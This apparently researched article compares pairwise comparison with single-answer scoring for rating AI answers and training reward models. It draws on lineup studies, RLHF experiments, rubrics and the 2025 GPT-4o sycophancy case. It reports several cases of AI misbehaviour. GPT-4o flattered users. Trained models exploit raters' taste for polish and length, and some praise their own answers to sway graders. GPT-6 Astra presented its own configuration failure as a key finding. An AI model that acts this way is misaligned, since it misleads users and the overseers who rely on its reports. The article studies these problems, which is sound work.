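Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers caught at most 9% of the errors in assertive answers, while Wu and Aji's still slightly favoured correct answers over badly wrong ones. These results don't show which format is better, because the studies used different questions, answers, raters and kinds of error. Suppose people catch 80% of blatant errors and 20% of subtle ones in either format. If one team tests absolute scoring on subtle errors and another tests comparison on blatant ones, comparison will look four times as good even though the format made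 no difference.

The studies also varied different features of presentation: Hosking and colleagues varied tone, while Wu and Aji varied length and the quality of the English. A result from one study therefore has no counterpart in the other. Their measures can't be converted into each other either, because an Elo rating depends on which other answers are in the pool, while a share of missed errors doesn't.

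None of these human studies compared the two formats in a fair test. Such a test would use one set of right and wrong answers, each in a confident and a hesitant version, and would randomly assign raters to a format, with the same time per answer. For every pair of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the researchers would compare how often the preferences implied by scores and the direct choices favoured the right one. They would also make this comparison separately for pairs in which the wrong answer was more confident.

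### Police lineups

Eyewitness researchers have compared formats on the same task for decades, often using staged crimes so that they know who the culprit is. In a simultaneous lineup, the witness sees the suspect together with several "fillers", who are known to be innocent. In a sequential lineup, the witness sees one face at a time and decides about each before seeing the next. The suspect is the culprit in some lineups and innocent in others.

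In the 1980s, the psychologists Rod Lindsay and Gary Wells proposed the sequential lineup, in which witnesses see one face at a time. They reasoned that witnesses would then have to compare each face with their memory instead of picking the closest match in the group. The case for scoring AI answers one at a time is similar. For many years the evidence seemed to support Lindsay and Wells. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* cites a review by Steblay and colleagues of the studies in which sequential lineups appeared to do better.

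Much of this evidence used the diagnosticity ratio, which divides the share of culprits that witnesses identify by the share of innocent suspects they identify. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* explains that the ratio was often higher for sequential lineups, but that it depends on both witnesses' ability to recognise a culprit and their willingness to pick anyone. For example, the lenient invented rater has a ratio of 84 to 50, or 1.7, and the strict one has a ratio of 50 to 16, or 3.1, although both have a d′ of 1. If seeing one face at a time only makes witnesses more cautious, the ratio will rise even though they are no better at recognising the culprit.

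A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids this problem. Researchers ask witnesses how confident they are, then plot hits against false alarms, first for only the most confident identifications and then for less confident ones as well. More cautious witnesses move along the same curve, while better discrimination produces a higher curve. (Likert scores for AI answers allow the same analysis, with each point on the scale as a possible pass mark.)

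Mickes and colleagues were the first to compare the two lineups in this way, and they unexpectedly found that simultaneous lineups did better. Some later laboratory studies found no difference, but every significant difference has favoured the simultaneous format.

One explanation, diagnostic feature-detection theory, is that witnesses who see all the faces together notice which features the faces share and stop relying on them. Similarly, if two AI answers both sound confident, their tone can't decide between them. But if only the wrong answer sounds confident, the theory gives no reason to expect that comparing the two will keep a judge from being swayed by its tone.

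Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*, tested the theory with statistical models that separate witnesses' caution from their ability to tell culprits from innocent suspects. They applied the models to a large collection of older studies, a new experiment and eight recent studies. Witnesses tended to be more cautious in sequential lineups, but their ability differed little, if at all, between the two formats. On this analysis, the advantage found earlier for sequential lineups came largely from caution.

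Researchers still disagree about which measure to use. Wixted and Mickes, who defend ROC analysis, acknowledge in *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* (2018) that the area under the curve and d′ can disagree about which format is better. Wells, Smalarz and Smith object to ROC analysis because it reduces a witness's three possible responses (picking the suspect, picking a filler or picking nobody) to two.

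Their objection came from research on showups, in which a witness sees only one person. A showup is the closest equivalent to scoring an AI answer on its own, and witnesses perform worse in showups than in simultaneous lineups. *The impact of fillers on lineup performance* describes the dispute over why. Witnesses may be better at telling the guilty from the innocent when they see several faces, or the fillers may just attract mistaken choices that would otherwise have landed on an innocent suspect. The second explanation wouldn't apply to AI answers. Police know in advance that a filler is innocent and can disregard the choice, but a developer collecting comparisons usually doesn't know which answer is wrong.

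## What each format records and what training does with it

A developer who receives the label "A is better" can't tell whether A was right, whether B was nearly as good, or whether both were useless. The rater may have known all of this but had no way to record it.

Wang and colleagues gave their annotators more options. They could choose among six degrees of preference, from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction, or say that neither answer was valid if both were too bad to compare meaningfully. The researchers excluded the "neither" verdicts from the training data because a reward model that learns from winners and losers can't use a pair without a winner.

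The label also leaves out the reason for the choice. *RewardAnything* (2025) criticises the usual "chosen" and "rejected" labels for lacking clear criteria, so a reward model must infer whether the winner was more accurate or just better written.

### The best of several failures

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, did any task well enough to meet Epoch's standard for employees. If Epoch had asked only which of two outputs was better, it would have ranked the six models without learning that even the best one's work fell short.

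Pass-fail verdicts would have shown the failure, but all six models would have tied at zero. A rubric records more. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the two leading models met 65% of the rubric items on average, yet Epoch would still have rejected or revised every output. The models may have met the easy items and missed the hard ones, so the 65% doesn't mean that they are two thirds of the way to replacing staff. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. In a simple count of rubric items, an error like that may lower the score no more than a small omission would.

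Comparisons can measure absolute quality if one side of every pair is a fixed piece of work of known quality. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports such a test, in which evaluators compare an AI agent's work on a freelance project with what a paid professional delivered. The best agent, Fable 5, did at least as well as the professional in 15.8% of projects.

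### Strict raters and equal scores

A score of 4 reflects both the rater's opinion of the answer and the rater's strictness, which, as *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out, can change over time. Suppose one rater scores everything a point lower than others would, and that rater judges most of the answers to legal questions. A reward model trained on the raw scores will learn to score answers about law lower than answers about cooking. This does no harm when the developer uses the model to choose between two answers to the same legal question, because the penalty applies to both. But if the developer uses it to keep only the answers that score above 3 in a collection covering many subjects, the developer will discard too many legal answers.

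Equal scores can also hide differences that annotators see. Wang and colleagues' annotators often preferred one of two answers they had scored equally. How much this matters depends on the training method. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

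This method also discards the main advantage of an absolute score, which is that it can show when a whole group of answers is poor. The training step uses only the differences between scores, so if every answer is wrong, and some score 1 and others 2, training still makes the answers that scored 2 more likely.

### Why averaging removes noise but not a presentation effect

Suppose one answer is right, and its rival is wrong but more polished. Let *g* be the right answer's lead in a rater's impression when only substance counts, and let *b* be the advantage that polish gives the wrong answer. Each rater also adds a random error *e*, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of *s*. The rater's impression of the difference is then

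D = g − b + e.

The rater is right whenever D is positive. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this happens with probability Φ((g − b) / s), where Φ is the same function as in Thurstone's law.

Now take the mean of *n* raters who make independent errors. Every rater's impression contains the same *g* and the same *b*, so the mean contains g − b too. The errors partly cancel. Their sum has a variance of ns², so their mean has a variance of s²/n and a standard deviation of s/√n. The probability that the mean favours the right answer is therefore

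P(right) = Φ(√n × (g − b) / s).

With 25 raters, the noise falls to a fifth, while the presentation effect stays the same. Differences in taste between raters average out, for example if some like headings and others dislike them, so *b* should include only the part of the effect that raters share.

In an invented example, the true gap *g* is 1. Comparison has a noise of 1, while single scoring has a noise of 1.7 for the difference between two scores, or about 1.2 per score.

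| Format and presentation effect | One rater is right | The mean of 25 raters is right |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison, no effect | 84% | over 99.9% |
| Scoring, no effect | 72% | 99.8% |
| Comparison, effect of 0.8 | 58% | 84% |
| Scoring, effect of 0.2 | 68% | 99% |
| Comparison, effect of 1.2 | 42% | 16% |

Without a presentation effect, comparison is clearly better for a single rater. But if polish counts for 0.8 in comparisons and only 0.2 in single scores, scoring is better despite being much noisier. Comparison would need a presentation effect below about 0.53 to beat scoring in this example. (The last column assumes that raters report how strongly they prefer an answer. If they only name a winner and the majority decides, 25 raters are right about 79% of the time with comparison and 97% with scoring.)

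In the last row, the presentation effect is larger than the true gap, so collecting more comparisons makes the result worse. One rater is right 42% of the time, 25 raters together 16%, and 100 raters together 2%.

For any one pair of answers, the number of raters doesn't change which format is better, because √n multiplies both sides equally, but it can for a set of pairs with different true gaps. Suppose the true gap is 2.5 in nine tenths of the pairs and 0.5 in the rest, with the same noise and presentation effects of 0.8 and 0.2. With one rater per pair, comparison gets 90% of the pairs right and scoring gets 88%. With 25 raters per pair, comparison gets 91% right and scoring gets 98%. A developer who chose comparison after a small pilot with one rater per pair would gain only one percentage point by paying for 24 more raters per pair.

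### Measured error rates

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured how often people are wrong in each format when the right answer is known. They ran seven experiments on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers in each, and five of the tasks had known answers. They randomly assigned each worker either to estimate a number for every item or to see the items in pairs and pick the one with the larger number. They then converted the estimates into choices, counting a tie as half an error.

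| Task | Wrong when comparing | Wrong when converted from estimates | Median time, comparing | Median time, estimating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between US cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

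Comparison produced fewer errors in every task. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two items by estimating each one and checking which number is larger, because the converted estimates would then have been about as accurate as the choices. Comparing was also faster, partly because workers who saw items in pairs gave about half as many answers. In the spelling task, they were so much faster, and still so often wrong, that many probably skimmed the paragraphs.

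An estimate contains more information than a choice, though, which can make up for some additional noise. The researchers pooled the answers of five workers at a time to estimate the true values in three of the tasks, then rescaled the values to a common range. For distances, the average squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with estimates. For spelling, where the error rates had been close, it was nearly the same with comparisons (0.358) and estimates (0.350).

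Shah and colleagues also proved that, with enough data, the error in both formats is proportional to the noise variance divided by the number of judgments. The better format therefore depends on how noisy each one is, not on how many judgments the developer collects. Their upper and lower limits on the error for comparison differ by a factor of at least 400,000, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how much less noisy comparison must be to be the better choice. They recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers.

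The proof assumes that errors average zero, so it leaves out any presentation effect that raters share. The tasks also gave polish little chance to matter, since a circle has no wording that could convey confidence. A pilot on AI answers would need to include polished wrong answers and several raters per item. Errors that remain after pooling the raters' judgments would point to a shared effect.

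The formats may also differ more on subjective tasks. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed data from these experiments to compare direct choices with converted estimates. The evidence of a difference was strongest for taglines, search results and people's ages, which the paper describes as the more subjective tasks. The paper used p-values to measure this evidence, and these depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference.

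### Training reward models on scores and on comparisons

To train a reward model on comparisons, a developer usually minimises

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Here *r* is the score the reward model gives an answer. The penalty is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point, and 1.31 if it trails by one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this method needs only the right order, not absolute labels. It also warns that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer. The penalty then pushes the reward model to score the confident answer higher.

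Training on absolute scores is more direct. A regression reward model learns to predict the rater's score by minimising the squared error.

Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same prompts and answers, starting from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks, each with one better and one worse answer.

| Labels used in training | RewardBench score |
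|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the penalty by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This weighting closed most of the gap between comparisons and scores, and the remaining 0.3 points are too small a difference to be meaningful on a test of this size. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded. Using both kinds of label gave the best result in the table, which suggests that each contained information the other lacked.

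Training on the annotators' reasons didn't help. Models trained to read both answers and write out the annotators' explanation before naming a winner scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for models trained only to name the winner.

The study compares what annotators recorded, not different ways of showing them the answers. They saw both answers while scoring, so comparison may already have influenced the helpfulness scores. RewardBench also tests only whether a reward model puts two answers in the right order.

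The two kinds of reward model differ more in what their scores mean. The regression model's scores typically stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means "perfectly helpful". The best comparison-trained model's scores ranged from −33.50 to 2.65, and they are meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. A developer can use either model to pick the best of ten answers, but needs the regression model's scores to see whether all ten are bad.

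A reward model can also read two answers at once, whatever labels it was trained on. In *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a model that compared two images of vehicles predicted preferences correctly 95% of the time, against 91% for one that scored each image separately. Wang and colleagues found the opposite with text, where none of the models that read both answers scored above 90.0. They suspect that picking the better answer is harder than scoring one, because it involves judging both first.

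Single scores require fewer judgments during training. Scoring 16 answers takes 16 judgments, but comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders. *Think Before You Score* (2026) makes this argument for image generation, so it trains its image generator with single scores and uses comparisons only to help train the scorer. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) also uses single scores to train its chatbot characters, but checks the results with both kinds of reward model so that a chatbot can't look better by exploiting the weaknesses of one.

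### How optimisation magnifies a small effect

With thousands of labels, random errors mostly cancel out, but the reward model still learns any taste for polish that the raters share. Even a weak taste can matter a lot in training. Suppose the reward equals correctness plus 0.2 times polish, and the same amount of training could raise either correctness by 0.1 or polish by 1. Raising correctness would add 0.1 to the reward and raising polish would add 0.2, so training would favour polish until it became harder to add. These numbers are invented, but it's usually easier to make a model sound confident than to make it correct more often. Wen and colleagues' models had little chance of becoming more accurate, and their wrong answers won more approval after training.

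Choosing among finished answers is less risky because the model doesn't change in response to the reward. Suppose correctness and polish vary independently and by the same amount. With the same weight of 0.2 on polish, the best-scoring of 64 answers will on average be 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in correctness and only about 0.5 above it in polish. This may be one reason Bansal and colleagues saw no runaway preference for either kind, although their best-of-64 picks did differ by label format.

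Developers usually limit the problem by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point. Wang and colleagues used such a penalty when they trained a chatbot with their best reward model, but its average answer still grew from 1,729 characters to 2,200 with one training method and to 1,843 with another. The researchers think the extra text was useful, because the chatbot trained with the first method also did much better on a benchmark that adjusts for length. Comparisons alone can't explain the growth, since the reward model had learned from both kinds of label.

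### Rubrics as rewards

If a presentation effect is the danger, developers can try to reward only what they have listed. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric for each prompt, based on a reference answer. In the simplest version, a model judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is

sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all weights.

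Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a common mistake 0.9. If a rubric has one essential, one important and one optional criterion, an answer that misses only the important one scores 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. A confident tone raises the score only if it is in the rubric or misleads the judge about whether the answer meets a criterion.

In a second version, the judge reads the rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The researchers used this version when they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians.

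| What guided the judge's rating in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer accounted for almost 8 of the 12 points gained. This fits Lin's finding that a judge with the official answer didn't need detailed criteria, although here a rubric helped further. In Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments, a single rating guided by the rubric did better than adding up scores for each item, so the benefit seems to come from telling the judge what to look for rather than from adding up the scores. Generic criteria such as "response is concise" did worse than criteria written for the prompt.

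HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing, so these results may overstate the rubric method's benefit. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an answer key, is a fairer test of correctness, and the relative gain over unguided ratings there was at most 7%. Gunjal and colleagues also argue that reward models trained on comparisons pick up superficial preferences for length and formatting, but they didn't include such a model as a baseline. The experiments show that criteria improve single scores, but they don't show whether those scores are better than comparisons.

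Rubrics can help even when a program can check the final answer. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rewarding only the correct result ignores the quality of the reasoning, so some researchers use rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematics.

### Thumbs-up ratings and the sycophantic GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company started to withdraw it on April 28.

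OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the shift worse.

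A user who presses thumbs-up rates a single answer, with no other answer beside it to make its manner stand out. A pleasing manner evidently earned approval anyway. But the case is poor evidence for ranking the formats, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI doesn't say how much each contributed. A thumbs-up may also mean that the answer was correct, or just that it was nice to read.

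Side-by-side comparisons didn't reveal the problem either. Before launching a model, OpenAI tries it on a small number of users and looks at measures such as thumbs ratings and preferences between two answers shown side by side. The results for this update looked good, as did most of the company's other tests. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

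## Formats that combine single judgment with comparison

Some researchers collect both single judgments and comparisons, because each records something the other leaves out. Model judges resisted the influence of style when they scored deceptive answers separately, and these researchers also hope to keep that resistance without losing the finer distinctions of a comparison. Song and colleagues used one such combination, in which translators marked errors in two translations side by side.

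The order of the steps matters because the first judgment can influence the second. A rater who has just preferred answer A may score it generously to match, while one who has just found a mistake in A is less likely to prefer it for its style. Developers therefore have to decide which judgment they most need to protect from this influence and ask for it first.

### Analysing each answer before comparing

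Jeong and colleagues designed PRePair for model judges, which often identified a flaw in an answer and then chose that answer anyway. The judge first receives the instruction and answer A, without B, and writes an analysis of how well A does the task. It does the same for B in a separate call. It then receives both answers with both analyses and picks the better answer, without giving scores at any stage.

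The table shows the percentage of choices that matched the human label. In the "joint analysis" version, the judge also writes an analysis of each answer in the same format, but sees both answers while writing.

| Judge | Deceptive pairs, plain comparison | Deceptive pairs, joint analysis | Deceptive pairs, PRePair | Ordinary pairs, plain comparison | Ordinary pairs, PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
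| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1 | 37.6 | 54.2 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.0 | 68.7 | 78.1 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

Joint analysis hardly helped GPT-3.5, so PRePair's benefit came from hiding the other answer while the judge wrote its analysis, rather than from the analysis itself. GPT-4o did equally well with joint analysis and PRePair, and both beat plain comparison by only one pair out of 319. Separate scores still worked slightly better for GPT-4o on these pairs (87.8%). On ordinary pairs, PRePair kept most of comparison's advantage over separate scores, although GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 lost about 3 points each.

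Jeong and colleagues report that PRePair improved accuracy on deceptive pairs by an average of 24% across six judges. This is a relative improvement, and the average gain is 11 percentage points. The size of the largest gain is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting baselines. PRePair brought a small Llama 3.1 model to 70.8%, but the model's accuracy with plain comparison is 48.6% in one table and 61.4% in another.

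Having the judge write criteria first may work about as well as hiding one answer while it assesses the other. GPT-3.5 scored 53.9% on the deceptive pairs when it wrote its own criteria for each question before comparing, and 58.3% when it also used PRePair.

PRePair takes three model calls per pair instead of one, but a developer can reuse each answer's analysis in later comparisons. Ranking six answers by comparing every pair takes 15 calls without the analyses and 21 with them. Jeong and colleagues didn't test the procedure on people, who would have to write notes on every answer and would still remember the first answer while reading the second. The deceptive pairs have clear right choices, but they test instruction following rather than factual accuracy. If a judge model fails to detect a false claim, its separate analysis may praise the claim too.

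### Correctness first, preference second

Another way to limit the influence of style is to use preferences only when the two answers are both correct or both incorrect. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) used this rule for long answers to general questions about images. For each pair, three experts judged whether each answer was correct, then said which was better or that the two were about equal. If the majority found only one answer correct, that answer won. Otherwise, the experts' preferences were used.

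Under this rule, polish can't outweigh a mistake that the experts noticed, but it can still keep them from noticing one. In the leap-year example, the rater who had never heard of the century rule would pass both answers and then prefer the polished wrong one.

The procedure requires three verdicts per pair instead of one, and Yasunaga and colleagues offered their experts $250 an hour. In early trials, all three experts agreed on an answer's correctness 61% of the time. New instructions to focus on major errors and omissions raised this to 75%. These questions had no answer key, so the researchers couldn't check how often the majority was right. They also didn't compare the procedure with a plain choice between the two answers.

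Raters can do better if they have something to check answers against. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators see retrieved reference notes while they score each answer on factual grounding, safety and format, and only then compare the answers side by side. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a check in which annotators saw the reference answer and were allowed to consider length, fluency and formatting only if the two answers were otherwise tied. Showing the reference answer greatly reduces how much a rater has to know, but it requires having one for every question.

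Scoring answers one at a time first can also reduce the number of comparisons a model judge has to make. In Landesberg's data, GPT-5 used so few different scores that the best of four answers almost always shared its score with another. When GPT-5 compared tied answers that had different reference ratings, it picked a winner 98% of the time, though it could have called a tie. So a developer could use scores to discard weak answers, then compare only those tied for first. The comparisons would not recover a good answer that had been discarded because its score was too low.

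### Comparisons for the order, ratings for the scale

The experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* also gave single judgments first, in this case to keep the comparisons from influencing the scores. Five experts in each of three kinds of Chinese painting looked at reference paintings for each score and then rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5. After two days' rest, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs.

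Comparison also raised the experts' agreement on individual pairs, as it had on rankings. Agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.37 for direct choices and 0.31 for the preferences implied by ratings. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs when they chose directly, and on 29% when their preferences were inferred from their ratings.

The researchers used the comparisons to order the paintings and the ratings to fix the scale. They chose as anchors a few paintings whose scores the experts had largely agreed on, at levels 2, 3 and 4. They then calculated Elo ratings from the comparisons, repeatedly pulling the anchors towards values that matched their scores. A final formula converts a painting's Elo rating *q* into a score *s* between 1 and 5:

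s = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(aq + b))),

where *a* and *b* are the values that best reproduce the anchors' scores.

As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. With anchors, the two sets of scores differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without them. The order of the paintings was almost identical either way, so the anchors mainly helped to set the scale.

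For AI answers, this could correct for a strict rater who judges most of the legal questions. If each subject had its own anchors, a 4 could mean the same for law as for cooking. But the study chose anchors that raters agreed on, and raters can agree that a confident wrong answer deserves a 4. Someone would need to verify the anchors for factual answers. Paintings have no correct answers, so the study can't show whether the combined scores would be more accurate than scores from either format alone.

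The comparisons took about 108 hours of the experts' time and the ratings about 7. The researchers equalised the number of judgments in one check, but not the number of hours. One expert's comparisons took about 7 hours on average, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' ratings took about an hour and a half in total and correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. The two correlations are measured against different rankings, but they suggest that a developer with a fixed budget might do better by hiring more people to rate.

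### Drawing criteria from comparisons

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, compare answers to find criteria missing from a rubric. For example, a rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide may give points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers that mention it get full marks, even if one adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. Some models also learn to praise their own answers with phrases like "the following advice is the most relevant", which can lead a model grader to score them too highly. A rubric's author is unlikely to foresee this, but the self-praise may stand out beside an answer without it.

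During training, a language model receives the question, the existing rubric and two answers, one from the model being trained and one from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Eight such comparisons yield about eight new criteria after duplicates are removed. A model grader then checks each answer separately against the old and new criteria. The reward comes entirely from these single judgments, since the comparisons are used to write criteria and not to pick a winner.

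As a control, Rezaei and colleagues had the same language model propose criteria after seeing only one answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method. AlpacaEval measures how often a model judge prefers the trained model's answers to a competitor's. GPQA (science) and GSM8K (school mathematics) have answer keys. All figures are percentages.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | GPQA | GSM8K |
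|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 34.7 | 79.2 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 36.2 | 79.9 |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 33.6 | 78.3 |
| Plus criteria from pairs | 55.0 | 30.4 | 38.1 | 80.5 |

Criteria drawn from pairs of answers did better than criteria drawn from single answers on all four measures. But the gain in correctness over human-written rubrics alone was small, about four of GPQA's 198 questions.

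Training on human-written rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points, but adjusting for length removed the whole gain. With criteria drawn from pairs of answers, the gain fell from 25 points to 2. As with Arena's adjustment, some of the lost gain may have reflected real quality. Still, checking answers one at a time against a list evidently didn't stop the model from winning by writing longer answers.

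The method requires no human work beyond writing the original rubrics, because a model does the comparing. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) starts from people's comparisons instead. Its 16 annotators chose between two research reports and gave their main reason in one to three sentences. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' verdicts on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. If annotators share a preference for polish, rubrics learned from their choices can reward it, but a developer can read the written criteria and delete any that do.

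### Locking the overall choice

In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) had raters compare two recordings before answering detailed questions about them. More than 1,900 native speakers of ten Indian languages made over 120,000 comparisons between recordings from seven speech-synthesis systems. For each pair, a rater read the text, listened to both recordings and chose A, B, "both good" or "both bad". After submitting this choice, the rater could no longer change it and saw six detailed questions about the same pair, including how expressive each voice was and whether it had skipped words. The researchers designed the task this way to avoid overloading raters and to keep them from justifying their choice after the fact.

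Locking the overall choice prevents the detailed questions from changing it, but the choice can still influence the detailed answers. A statistical model trained on some of the languages correctly predicted the overall choice from the six detailed answers 86% of the time in the other languages. Anand and colleagues conclude that raters apply stable criteria. However, the same result would appear if raters who had chosen A then favoured A on every question, much as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked irrelevant answers as factually wrong.

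This order could do harm when the answers are factual. A rater who discovers a mistake while answering the detailed questions can't go back and change their choice, so the recorded choice reflects a first impression, which a confident tone probably influences most. The design makes more sense for speech, where much of what researchers want to measure is the listener's immediate reaction.

Raters must give seven answers per pair instead of one, but the researchers don't report how long this took. They also didn't try the opposite order or check the raters' answers against known errors. They could have used skipped words for this check, because they had the text of every recording.

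### The "both bad" option

A "both bad" button adds an absolute verdict to a comparison and takes raters almost no extra time. The instructions in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reserve the equivalent option, "Neither response is valid", for serious failures, such as when neither answer is correct, and only when both answers deserve no more than 2 out of 5 for helpfulness.

Wang and colleagues discarded such votes, but Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, show how a reward model can learn from them. They treat rejection as a third option with a fixed score of zero, which changes the Bradley–Terry formula to

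P(A chosen) = exp(a) / (1 + exp(a) + exp(b))

P(both rejected) = 1 / (1 + exp(a) + exp(b)).

If answer A scores 1 and answer B scores 0, raters choose A 58% of the time and reject both answers 21% of the time. If both scores are 3 points lower, raters reject both answers 84% of the time. Without the option to reject both, raters would choose A 73% of the time in either case. With that option, a score above zero means that an answer is acceptable for that question.

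Rho and Lee tested this on film reviews, using a program that detects positive sentiment, plus random noise, in place of human raters. When the system picked the best of 32 texts, its reward model wrongly accepted an unacceptable text for 210 of 1,000 prompts, compared with 104 when the system wrote only one text. Writing more texts made it more likely that at least one bad text would score high by luck. Working in two batches with a stricter pass mark reduced the number of wrong acceptances to 63. The simulated ratings depended only on sentiment and noise, not polish, so the test doesn't show whether the option helps against presentation effects.

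Raters can choose "both bad" only when they notice that both answers are bad. The label can also be ambiguous. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* gave annotators a single option covering "both bad" and "cannot judge", so an annotator who chose it may have found both answers bad or may not have known enough to judge them.

The "both are bad" option also makes results depend again on how strict voters are. In votes analysed by *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. The share of "both are bad" votes had risen. After accounting for changes in prompts, models and the interface, the study attributes any remaining rise to the voters. If voters have become more demanding, the same pair of answers could get a winner one year and "both are bad" the next.
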